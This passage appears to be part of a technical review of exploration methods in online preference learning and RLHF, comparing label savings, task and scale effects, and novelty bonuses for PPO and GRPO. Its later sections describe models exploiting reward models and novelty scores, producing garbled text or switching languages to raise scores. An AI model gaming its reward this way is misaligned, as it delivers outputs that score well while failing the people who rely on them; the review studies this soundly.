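Liu and colleagues' method, SEA, also updates the language model. It chooses only the first response by Thompson sampling and picks the second to make the outcome as uncertain as possible. On the Reddit summaries, with a reward model as the oracle, SEA needed two to five times fewer labels than passive online DPO to reach the same win rate.

Some of this saving doesn't come from exploration. SEA also trains the language model on pairs labelled by its own ensemble, and these extra labels don't count towards the budget. In an ablation with the 1-billion-parameter model, choosing responses actively improved on passive sampling, and adding the ensemble's labels improved the results again. The order was the same when each system generated several responses at test time and used an ensemble to pick one. The passive system also learned an ensemble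 for this comparison, so the benefit of active choice can't be due to the ensemble's help at test time. A system with a fixed language model, like that of Dwaracherla and colleagues, stopped improving once its reward model had converged.

Liu and colleagues also reran XPO, updating the model continuously instead of in three large rounds. XPO did slightly better than passive DPO with the 1-billion-parameter model but worse with the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. APL, an active preference learning method that selects pairs using DPO's implicit reward, saved many labels with the smallest model and almost none with the largest. They did not include SELM as a baseline.

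The ranking of APL and XPO reversed when GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels instead of the reward model. APL improved quickly at first but passive DPO overtook it, while XPO finished ahead of passive DPO. SEA remained the most efficient. The curves were noisier than with the reward model, so the reversal may be partly due to chance.

The best way to explore also depends on who supplies the labels. Poor responses do little harm when paid annotators judge them, but more when users of a live product see them. In SEA's tests, choosing only the most uncertain pairs trained a good final model but showed worse responses during training than the other two strategies tested. Drawing both responses by Thompson sampling kept response quality high but trained the model more slowly.

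### Gemma with 20,000 labels instead of 200,000

The largest experiment is by some of the researchers who ran the Gemini Nano study. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts that included writing, coding and mathematics. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched offline training on 200,000. They used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both to simulate the human raters and to evaluate the results.

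They compared four training schemes, all of which learn a separate reward model:

- Offline training collects every label on the starting model's responses, fits the reward model, and then trains the language model.
- Periodic training does this repeatedly, collecting 25,600 new labels each time from the latest language model.
- Online training updates both models after every 64 labels. It draws 16 responses per prompt and sends a random two to the rater.
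- Information-directed exploration adds an ensemble of 100 networks to online training and sends the pair whose outcome they disagree about most.

The difference between the last two schemes nearly isolates the effect of exploration. Asghari and colleagues plot both learning curves and describe the gains from exploration as enormous, but they don't report how many labels it saves relative to online training. The tenfold figure is relative to offline training, so it includes the benefit of continuous updates. It also includes the effect of what they call an affirmative nudge, a small positive constant added to each reinforcement signal. Without it, their online training eventually collapsed unless they lowered the learning rate, which reduced performance.

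One of their examples shows how random pairs can waste labels. When the model was asked whether a comment was positive or negative, its 16 responses included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a rater's choice between those two would reveal almost nothing. The ensemble instead selected "positive" and "Neutral", which are different answers, so the rater's choice would show which one is better.

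This selection rule is infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in the earlier study. It may have succeeded here because the language model improves during training, so fewer of its candidates are clearly poor.

Exploration uses a tenth as many labels as offline training, but about four-fifths as many generated responses. By the paper's description, the exploration run generates about 32 responses per label, 16 for the labelled prompt and 16 for another prompt that trains the language model without a new label. That is about 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels. Offline training generates about four responses per label, or 800,000 for 200,000 labels.

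The paper also projects that 1 million labels with exploration would match 1 billion offline. To get this figure, the group fitted each curve with

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Under this formula, the saving grows in proportion to $n^{\,b_{\text{explore}}/b_{\text{offline}}-1}$. For it to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at 1 million, the exponent for exploration must be about 2.2 times the offline one. Both curves must also keep climbing towards a win rate of 100%. The training set had 200,000 prompts, so the projection extends the offline curve 5,000-fold. Learning curves in the Gemini Nano study levelled off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of the reward model. If exploration levelled off in the same way, the saving could be far smaller than the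 projection.

The reported savings also have different baselines:

| Study | What the labels train | Baseline | Labels for the baseline | Labels with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Reward model only | Passive sampling | 30,000 | About 3,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Reward and language models | Passive online DPO | Two to five times as many as SEA | |
| Asghari and colleagues | Reward and language models | Offline training | 200,000 | Under 20,000 |

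SEA's two- to fivefold saving in labels is the most relevant figure for a developer who already trains online. Asghari and colleagues put the savings from earlier active methods in the same range. Their review includes the active-query method of Ji, He and Gu, which also selects the comparisons to label.

### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection. It compared a version of APL with random selection in online DPO, using the same number of labels for each and three seeds. The table shows win rates over the SFT model on harmlessness prompts, for the two stronger judges.

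| Judge | Model | Random selection | APL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5 ± 2.9 | 78.5 ± 5.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5 ± 2.2 | 65.1 ± 3.1 |
| Skywork reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1 ± 2.8 | 72.7 ± 2.2 |
| Skywork reward model | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9 ± 3.2 | 61.5 ± 1.7 |
| Skywork reward model | Gemma-2B | 73.6 ± 2.9 | 72.7 ± 1.0 |

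Random selection does better than APL in five of the six rows, and its 18.7-point lead on Qwen3-1.7B with GPT-5-mini is far too large to be noise. With two weaker reward models, APL had the higher win rate in five of six comparisons, but some of the random-selection runs had collapsed, which makes win rates unreliable. In one Gemma-2B run, all 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500, yet the win rate had risen above 70%.

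Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs are already informative because the current model writes varied, relevant responses. APL's selection rule may also be a problem. It first picks the prompts where the model's responses have the highest entropy, meaning the lowest average log-probability. A request for a poem has high entropy because many different poems would do, even if the model has learned exactly which ones raters like. The rule as written also favours prompts that call for long responses.

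APL then picks the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, the ones whose outcome the model predicts most confidently. With a gap of 3, a pair's weight in the DPO update is 0.05 if the oracle's label matches the model's prediction and 0.95 if it doesn't. The rule therefore helps catch confident mistakes but wastes labels when the model is usually right. An ensemble method would instead select pairs on which plausible reward functions disagree. The result is evidence against this version of APL, but it doesn't test Thompson sampling.

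Other studies also find that the selection rule matters. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), APL did well on a Gemma model but worse than random selection on Llama-2. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested selection rules on Anthropic's recorded preference data, averaging results over 50 runs. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first but later came close to the best method, which also accounted for how well the labelled pairs covered the data. That experiment measured only reward model accuracy and didn't train a language model.

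### Would the savings survive with human raters?

The large label savings come from simulations that suit these methods well. Dwaracherla et al. and Asghari et al. both simulated preference labels with the Bradley-Terry model, and their learners assumed the same model. Real raters can disagree for reasons that no single reward function captures. An ensemble might then keep choosing pairs that look uncertain only because the Bradley-Terry model fits them badly, and more labels would not resolve that uncertainty.

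Human labels also take time to collect. The Gemma run updated its models after every 64 labels, or about 310 times for 20,000 labels. If raters took an hour to return each batch, collecting the labels would take 13 days of round-the-clock work. Larger batches would be quicker, but the method would choose more of its comparisons using outdated estimates.

The cost of computation is a weaker objection. Oh and colleagues report that APL took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training on an H200 GPU, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The extra 172 seconds would cost about 14 cents at an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour. If a human label costs at least that much, active selection pays for itself by saving one label per cycle. If a reward model provides the labels instead, each extra label takes a fraction of a second of computation, so random selection with more labels is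 likely to be cheaper.

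## Does the gain depend on the task, the model or its size?

The gain probably depends on the task, but the published experiments can't show how. Theory predicts that a bonus helps most where good answers are rare. GEB's largest gains fit this prediction, since they come from mathematics problems that the starting model usually fails, but nobody ran the same test on easy problems. DEPO's gain in code generation, however, is smallest on the hard problems. The evidence on size is weaker still, because no scaling curve exists for any of these bonuses and the largest models tested against plain DPO have about 8 billion parameters.

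### Mathematics with the easy problems removed

Li and colleagues designed one experiment specifically for rare answers. They took DAPO-Math-17K, a set of 17,000 mathematics problems, and dropped the 5,000 that their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two samples, leaving 12,000. They used a verifier, a program that checks the final answer, as the oracle instead of the reward model. Each preference pair had one correct and one wrong response.

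They measured pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct:

| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 89.80 | 57.78 | 23.23 |
| GEB, based on $-\pi$ | 92.80 | 64.59 | 28.23 |
| GEB, based on $1/\pi$ | 93.00 | 65.78 | 29.48 |
| GEB, based on arctanh | 92.80 | 64.59 | 29.38 |

All three versions beat plain DPO on all three benchmarks. The OlympiadBench scores are consistent with a test set of 675 problems, which would mean the best version solved 54 more than DPO did. That difference is about three standard errors, too large for the choice of test problems to explain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 6.25-point gain there is about two problems. The table gives one score per method without error margins, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

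Measured in odds, GEB's gain doesn't grow with the difficulty of the benchmark. The best version multiplied the odds of solving a problem by 1.51 on MATH-500, 1.40 on OlympiadBench and 1.38 on AIME 2025. In percentage points, GEB gained more on the two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025, as the theory would suggest. Odds allow a fairer comparison because DPO had already reached 89.80 on MATH-500, which left little room for a gain in percentage points.

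The experiment lacks a control that repeats the same training on the 5,000 discarded easy problems. If GEB raised pass@16 just as much in that run, rarity would not explain the gain. The harder set also has more than twice as many problems, so a fair test would draw equal numbers from each set.

The filter also keeps many problems whose answers aren't especially rare. A problem that the model solves 20% of the time has a 64% chance of being kept after two samples, yet 16 samples would include a correct answer 97% of the time. A problem that the model never solves can't supply a pair, because every pair needs a correct response. Li and colleagues don't report the most useful figure, which would be the number of problems with at least one correct response in each round, with and without the bonus. An increase in that number would be direct evidence of discovery.

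Pass@16 favours models that give varied answers. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each on 20% of attempts. The first model scores 50% with either one attempt or 16, while the second scores 20% with one and 97% with 16. GEB's gains could therefore come from more varied answers without any improvement in the typical answer. Scores for the untrained model would also help, since plain DPO may have narrowed the range of problems that Qwen2.5-7B could already solve, in which case the bonus might only have prevented a loss.

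Tuning is a smaller concern. None of the three bonus weights (50, 0.05 and 0.000005) is among the five values that Li and colleagues list for their chat experiments, so they probably ran a new search, which would again favour GEB.

### Code problems by difficulty

Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested DEPO on code by training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on some programming problems from LiveCodeBench and evaluating it on others. For each training problem, the model wrote two programs, and the one that passed more test cases became the preferred response. Ties went to the program with fewer compilation or runtime errors. The table shows pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, after three rounds.

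| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Plain DPO | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| SE-POPO | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

DEPO leads DPO by 4.9 points on easy problems, 4.3 on medium and 1.0 on hard. XPO leads DPO by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 on the same splits. Neither method has its largest gain on the hard split, which complicates the prediction.

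The labels "medium" and "hard" may not reflect how rare correct programs are, however. Before training, the model solved fewer medium problems than hard ones, so correct programs were rarest on the medium split. DEPO's odds of success were 1.37 times DPO's on medium problems, compared with 1.23 times on easy ones and 1.13 times on hard ones. That fits the prediction a little better, although easy problems still gained more than hard ones.

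Plain DPO also had its greatest success on the medium split, where it raised the score from 3.8 to 14.5 without a bonus. Correct programs were rare, but the model still found them during training. The labelling rule probably helped, because a program that passes three tests beats one that passes two, so the model can improve step by step before it writes a complete solution. The theoretical example where online DPO gets stuck has no intermediate responses that lead towards the good one. Skills also carry over between programming problems, as they do between chat prompts.

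These figures come without error margins or the number of test problems, and XPO's gains are too small to interpret on their own. DEPO's 4.9-point gain on easy problems is harder to dismiss, but it suggests a benefit other than finding rare answers, since the untrained model already solved more than half of those problems.

### Why chat and knowledge tests don't settle the question

The chat experiments can't test the prediction, because no group checked whether good answers were rare to begin with. The score also depends on a judge's preference, so a small improvement in style across many prompts can raise it as much as a few answers that plain DPO would never have found.

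GEB offers the closest comparison between chat and mathematics. In its five repeated chat runs with the usual KL penalty, the three versions on average multiplied DPO's odds of beating the starting model by 1.07 on Llama-3-8B and 1.16 on Mistral. The mathematics figures are much higher, at 1.38 to 1.51, but the difference may not come from the task, because the chat measure compares single answers while the mathematics measure allows 16 attempts, and the models and oracles also differ.

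Li and colleagues also tested their chat-trained Llama models on MATH-500. Across the three versions of GEB and three kinds of penalty, the difference from DPO ranged from −1.4 to +3.4 points and averaged +1.0, or about five problems. Adding the bonus during chat training thus produced a small mathematics gain at most, though it could hardly have uncovered new solutions to problems that weren't in the training data.

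On knowledge tests there is often little for a bonus to add to. Three rounds of plain DPO in the DEPO paper moved MMLU from 62.61 to 63.08, and DEPO finished at 63.23. TruthfulQA is more informative because training did change it. Plain DPO raised that score by 6.11 points, and DEPO added only another 0.21. On GSM8K, DPO added 5.61 points and DEPO a further 1.01. (The DPO scores in this comparison may come from another group's runs.)

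Zhang and colleagues also found little difference on academic benchmarks. Averaged over six of them, SELM led iterative DPO by 0.5 points on Zephyr-7B and 0.2 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These results suggest that the bonuses do little damage to other abilities, but the benchmarks don't test whether a bonus finds rare answers.

### Do bonuses work better with verifiable rewards?

Mathematics and code also allow training without preference pairs. A program checks each answer, and a policy-gradient method makes correct ones more likely. Rare answers matter here because if none of the sampled answers to a problem is correct, there is no correct answer to reinforce.

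*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) first tested exploration without training. A model wrote a large pool of answers to each question. The paper's method, RepExp, then built a varied subset by repeatedly adding the answer whose internal representation differed most from those already picked. RepExp uses the same kind of covariance formula as DEPO's uncertainty radius. The score was the number of answers the verifier had to check before finding a correct one.

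RepExp helped most on the hardest questions, as predicted. On the hardest problems in Game-of-24, an arithmetic puzzle, it cut the number of checks by a factor of three for Microsoft's Phi-4. This is better evidence about difficulty than GEB's experiment because the same model and method were tested on both easy and hard questions. But RepExp only selected from answers that the model had already written, and finding a rare answer in a large pool is easier than training a model to produce one.

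They then added a similar bonus to the training reward for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the AIME 2024 problems, the resulting model was as likely to succeed within 80 attempts as a model trained without the bonus was within 256. Training without the bonus had raised the success rate with few attempts but lowered it below the untrained model's with many. The bonus largely prevented that drop but slightly reduced the success rate with few attempts. GEB's pass@16 gains could have the same cause. A chat user usually sees one answer, so this benefit may not carry over to AlpacaEval.

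A bonus may add little if the starting model already tries many approaches. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a bonus for agents that answer questions by retrieving paragraphs. An attempt earned the bonus if it retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The agent trained with the bonus could solve four problems that the untrained model could not, but could no longer solve three that the untrained model could. Training on correctness alone brought a larger net gain. The untrained model already used 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem, which may explain the result.

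Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, report that a novelty bonus given only for correct answers worsened mathematics results on three models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Their remedy, ExpDis, gives the bonus to a separate explorer model, trains a student on the explorer's shortest correct solutions, and then continues training the student without the bonus. They report better results for the student than for ordinary training on all three models.

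That table has a serious problem. The next one shows the scores for a single attempt:

| Model | Before training | Trained without bonus | Trained with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.42 | 45.63 | 45.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.06 | 62.58 | 62.20 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 27.95 | 29.63 | 29.21 |

In every row, the score with the bonus lies three-quarters of the way from the starting score to the score after training without the bonus. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, starts at 43.42 and gains 2.21 points without the bonus. Three-quarters of that gain is 1.66, which gives 45.08, the score with the bonus. The pattern also holds for 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 attempts, and all 21 scores fit it to within 0.01 points. Separate training runs would not produce this, so the scores look calculated, perhaps as placeholders that stayed in the paper.

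The scores for a baseline trained four times as long are similarly odd, because all 21 fall halfway between the scores for ordinary training and those for a single round of ExpDis. Punjwani and Goldblum also describe a separate test with three random seeds in which the direct bonus lowered accuracy, so their conclusion may still be right. But the table can't show that a direct bonus hurts or that ExpDis beats longer training.

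Results from tasks with verifiable rewards, even if sound, would apply only partly to online preference optimization. Those experiments can test whether rewarding novelty helps a model find correct answers to hard problems, but the bonuses in XPO and SELM don't reward novelty directly, and chat prompts rarely have a single right answer.

### Different starting models

For SELM and COPO, the gain over plain DPO was larger on Zephyr-7B than on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger model that had already been through preference training. Exploration might help a weaker model more because there are more good responses it doesn't yet produce. However, SELM's two gains differ by only about half a point, well within seed noise, and COPO's gains are measured against a baseline taken from other work.

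GEB's gain over DPO differed little between models. Averaged over its three versions and three penalties, it was 1.66 points on Mistral and 1.31 on Llama-3-8B. The older bonuses' gains changed sign between these two models, but they come from single runs, which are less reliable than GEB's repeated runs.

### Does a larger model gain more or less?

These are the starting models on which groups have compared a bonus with plain DPO in online training:

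| Nominal parameters | Starting model | Bonuses tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion | Pythia after SFT | XPO |
| 7 billion | Zephyr-7B | SELM, VPO, COPO |
| 7 billion | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | XPO, DPO-COV |
| 7 billion | Mistral-Instruct | XPO, SELM, VPO, GEB |
| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-7B | GEB |
| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | XPO, SE-POPO, DEPO |
| 8 billion | Llama-3-8B after SFT | XPO, SELM, VPO, SE-POPO, GEB, DEPO |
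| 8 billion | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SELM, COPO |
| Not disclosed | A small PaLM 2 | VPO |

The table leaves out DENPO, which Nan and colleagues didn't compare with plain DPO, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma experiment, which had no bonus in the loss.

Only the Pythia experiment by Liu and colleagues varies size within one design. XPO slightly outperformed passive DPO at 1 billion parameters but fell behind it at the two larger sizes. The larger models may already have written good summaries often enough that extra exploration only hurt. But three sizes on one summarisation task are too few to establish a trend, and a bonus weight that suits the smallest model may not suit the largest. SEA stayed ahead at all three sizes, so the decline doesn't apply to exploration in general.

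Tuyls and colleagues found the opposite trend with RepExp. Across models that included Qwen2.5 versions from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, stronger models benefited more, and the weakest gained nothing or did worse. RepExp measures novelty using the model's own internal representations, which are probably more informative in a stronger model. XPO doesn't use them, so the two trends can both be real. The RepExp trend also comes entirely from selecting answers, because the training experiment used only one model, with 7 billion parameters.

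*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) reports better final results as the reward model grows from 3 to 70 billion parameters. The experiment varied the size of the model that scores the responses, so it doesn't show how exploration affects a larger language model.

A proper scaling test would train several sizes from one model family, with and without the bonus, using the same prompts and oracle and tuning the bonus weight separately at each size. Comparing the gains at two sizes involves four noisy averages. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, detecting a 1-point difference between those gains would take about 31 runs of each method at each size, or roughly 125 in total. Detecting a 1-point gain at a single size would take half as many runs per method, and no group has published even that many for a language model.

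## Do exploration incentives improve PPO?

Adding a novelty reward to PPO or a closely related method makes the trained model's responses clearly more varied, but its effect on quality is much less certain. In the most direct comparison with plain PPO, novelty rewards increased PPO's reward gain by only about 5%. The PbPO method scores 4 to 8 points higher than online PPO on academic benchmarks, but it also changes how the reward model learns, so only part of that lead can come from exploration.

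### Exploring without new labels

PPO's learned reward model can score any response, so PPO, unlike iterative DPO, can learn from thousands of new responses without new labels. Exploration then means searching for responses that the reward model scores highly.

This search depends on the accuracy of the reward model. Suppose the reward model gives a good summary a score of 2 and mistakenly gives a garbled one a score of 4. A bonus that leads PPO to try the garbled summary exposes it to this error, and nothing in training corrects the score. If people compared the two summaries, their labels would show the mistake. Methods that use uncertainty to choose pairs for labelling, such as that of Asghari and colleagues, can correct errors in this way.

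In most of the published DPO experiments, new labels can't provide this correction either, because the oracle is itself a fixed reward model.

### What PPO's KL and entropy terms already do

Plain PPO already contains an incentive for variety. With the KL penalty included, a response's score is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \pi(y \mid x) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

On average, the middle term is an entropy bonus, which favours responses that the current model rarely writes. The last term penalises responses that the reference model rarely writes. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and a response has a log-probability of −115 under the current model and −120 under the reference model. The middle term adds 11.5 and the last term subtracts 12, for a net penalty of 0.5. Neither term includes a count of the responses the model has already tried.

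Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, removed the reference-model term from the KL penalty and kept an entropy bonus, which they divided by response length so that longer answers wouldn't get a larger bonus. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using RLOO, a policy-gradient method that needs no value network. At a learning rate where KL-penalised training works well, every model began to exploit the reward model, whatever the weight of the entropy bonus.

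Lowering the learning rate tenfold stabilised the smallest and largest models, but the smallest did about as well with an entropy weight of zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its SFT starting point. Çağatan and Akgün explain that the KL penalty grows as the model drifts from the reference, while the entropy bonus keeps rewarding less likely text. They used one seed per setting and replaced the KL penalty with the entropy bonus instead of combining the two, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a small entropy bonus could help ordinary PPO.

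### Curiosity-driven RLHF

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) keeps the KL penalty and adds a reward for novelty. Its method, CD-RLHF, trains a small network to predict how the reference model's internal representation will change when the language model adds its next token. A large prediction error counts as novelty. The language model earns the reward only when it picks a token other than its most likely one, which happens about 20% of the time.

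In principle, familiar text stops receiving a novelty reward as the network learns to predict it. However, the method rescales the rewards by their spread, so their overall size need not shrink as the prediction errors do. The printed formula divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation, which would make the rewards grow as the errors shrink, but this may be a misprint.

The CD-RLHF paper compares its method with plain PPO on four models and two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and following instructions (UltraFeedback). The reward scores come from the reward model used in training. Variety is a combined measure of how many one- to five-word sequences are distinct across ten responses to the same prompt.

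| Task and model | Reward: SFT | PPO | CD-RLHF | Variety: SFT | PPO | CD-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Gemma-2B | −0.52 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| TL;DR, Gemma-7B | 0.62 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| TL;DR, Llama-3.2-1B | −0.31 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| TL;DR, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.32 | 3.33 | 3.49 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| UltraFeedback, Gemma-2B | −1.45 | −1.01 | −0.90 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
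| UltraFeedback, Gemma-7B | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-1B | −0.03 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.59 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Variety and the paper's three other diversity measures rose in all eight comparisons. On the summaries, the novelty reward restored between 8% and 51% of the variety that PPO had removed.

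CD-RLHF earned a higher reward than PPO in five comparisons, a lower reward in two and the same reward in one. PPO raised the reward by an average of 0.98, and CD-RLHF added another 0.05. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a reward 0.05 higher than another's wins about 51% of the time. The scores come without error margins, so the difference could be due to chance.

GPT-4 judged CD-RLHF's set of responses more diverse than PPO's 46% to 58% of the time on summaries and 62% of the time on average on UltraFeedback. These win rates don't show that the responses were better. In a separate test of summary quality with Llama-3.2-3B, CD-RLHF won 27 comparisons and lost 23. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about two-thirds of the time.

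The best evidence that CD-RLHF improves quality comes from MT-Bench, where it scored 0.10 to 0.47 points out of 10 higher than PPO with all four models. On summarization with Gemma-2B, it also reached a reward comparable to PPO's final one after 2,500 steps instead of 4,640. This fits with faster exploration, but it is a single run.

PPO and CD-RLHF used the same data and number of samples, but CD-RLHF had an extra setting to tune, a novelty weight of 0.04 to 0.08 depending on the model and task. A larger KL coefficient can also make PPO's outputs more varied, though this lowers reward somewhat. Sun and colleagues tested Gemma-2B with two KL coefficients and two sampling temperatures, and CD-RLHF's outputs were more varied than PPO's at each. A fuller test would tune PPO to match CD-RLHF's variety and then compare rewards.

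Of these experiments, CD-RLHF also comes closest to adding a representation-based bonus to PPO with a learned preference reward. Zhang, Tang and colleagues used DEPO's bonus in a DPO-style loss, while Tuyls and colleagues trained with a program that checked answers.

### Rewarding responses that differ from each other

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Darling, a method that multiplies each response's quality score by a diversity score. A fixed reward model supplies the quality score. The diversity score is the share of the group's other responses that a separate classifier judges to have a different meaning.

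The incentive can be very strong. Suppose seven of eight responses make the same point and each has a quality score of 1. Each differs in meaning from only one of the other seven, so its final score is 1/7, or about 0.14. If the eighth response makes a different point, its final score is higher than theirs even with a quality score of 0.2.

They trained one model per method on 10,000 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The quality figures are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates, judged by GPT-4o. The last column gives the number of responses with distinct meanings on NoveltyBench, a diversity benchmark.

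| Starting model and method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 2.08 |
| GRPO without normalisation | 52.6 | 2.28 |
| GRPO with a reward for unlikely responses | 45.6 | 3.53 |
| Darling | 55.2 | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, before training | 44.6 | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 73.3 | 2.31 |
| GRPO with a reward for unlikely responses | 69.5 | 3.15 |
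| Darling | 80.4 | 4.26 |

Darling leads plain GRPO by 6.4 points on the 8B model, but it also drops a step that divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Dropping that step from plain GRPO raises its score by 3.8 points, which leaves a lead of 2.6 for the diversity reward. The same change shrinks the lead on Arena-Hard creative writing prompts from 7.7 points to 0.7, though the gain in variety hardly changes. The 70B comparison has no plain GRPO run without this normalisation, so part of Darling's 7.1-point lead there may also come from dropping it.

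Rewarding unlikely responses comes closest to the likelihood bonuses in XPO and GEB. It increased variety but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.1 points on the 8B model and 3.8 on the 70B model.

### PbPO collects new labels

Chen Jia's *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* combines exploration with caution about the reward model. In each episode, PbPO works as follows:

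1. A second language model, the enhancer, learns to write responses that differ from the main model's in directions that past comparisons have covered poorly.
2. GPT-4 compares the enhancer's responses with the main model's.
3. The method considers every reward model that fits the labels almost as well as the best one (the confidence set). It trains the main model to improve on its previous version under whichever of these makes the improvement look smallest.

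Jia calls the last step reward-aware exploration, but it is pessimistic because it favours changes that are improvements under all the plausible reward models. The practical version approximates this step by alternating updates to the two models. Only the enhancer is designed to find unfamiliar responses, so that they can be labelled.

The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. An episode collects 32 labels, so 300 episodes use about 9,600.

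| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| Online PPO, 300 episodes | 49.9 | 67.6 |
| PbPO, 100 episodes | 52.7 | 69.0 |
| PbPO, 300 episodes | 57.1 | 71.8 |
| PbPO with token-level rewards, 300 episodes | 57.6 | 72.4 |

PbPO beats online PPO with a third as many episodes. The scores are averages over three seeds, with error margins of 0.2 to 0.7 points on each benchmark, so ordinary noise can't explain leads of 4.2 to 7.7 points. But it is unclear whether the seeds cover separate training runs or only repeated evaluations. The paper doesn't describe an equal search over settings for PPO, and PbPO also uses computation to train the enhancer.

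Some of PbPO's gains are surprisingly large. MMLU accuracy on LLaMA2-7B rose from 48.3% to 57.1%, whereas three rounds of DPO in the DEPO paper changed it by less than half a point. In an ablation, removing the enhancer lowered PbPO's final scores, but removing the pessimistic step lowered them much more, so most of its advantage seems to come from how it handles uncertainty in the reward model. Jia reports better quality but doesn't measure diversity.

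### Can novelty lead to the reward model's errors?

A model can exploit both the novelty measure and the reward model in these methods. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that incoherent text can inflate a novelty score. One set of example summaries from CD-RLHF shows signs of this. One summary contains the non-word "grearndschools", and another turns an interest in speech pathology into "SPEECH/PHARM/PEDIATRIC psychology". The five PPO summaries of the same post have no comparable errors. One example doesn't show how common the problem is, but such errors would be easy to count.

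When Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced their meaning classifier with a count of unusual four-word sequences, the model raised its diversity score on mathematics problems by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its average accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO and 26.9% for Darling.

Rewarding novelty too much can also reduce quality. When Sun and colleagues rewarded novelty on every token instead of about 20% of them, the summary reward fell from 0.95 to 0.88, below plain PPO's 0.90, with no lasting gain in variety.

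Methods for tasks with checkable answers limit the exploration bonus, but these limits don't transfer well to a learned reward model. *ExTra* (2026) rewards novelty only among correct answers. Chat training could require a minimum reward score instead, but a response that exploits the reward model would easily meet it. *CDE* (2025) caps the bonus at a fraction of the absolute value of the task reward. With a learned reward model, a score of −3 would allow as large a bonus as a score of 3.

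The KL penalty is still the main protection, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the most popular one as of 2026. PbPO's pessimism addresses the problem more directly, since a response gains little if only some plausible reward models score it highly. It can't help with an error that all the models share.

Reward exploitation also happens without a novelty bonus. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fiction against a fixed scoring rubric. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve. Comparing training reward with win rate for PPO, with and without a novelty reward, would measure how much risk the novelty reward adds. CD-RLHF's higher MT-Bench scores are mildly reassuring, but they don't measure how the reward model's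 score diverges from an independent judge's during training.

### How the evidence compares with DPO's

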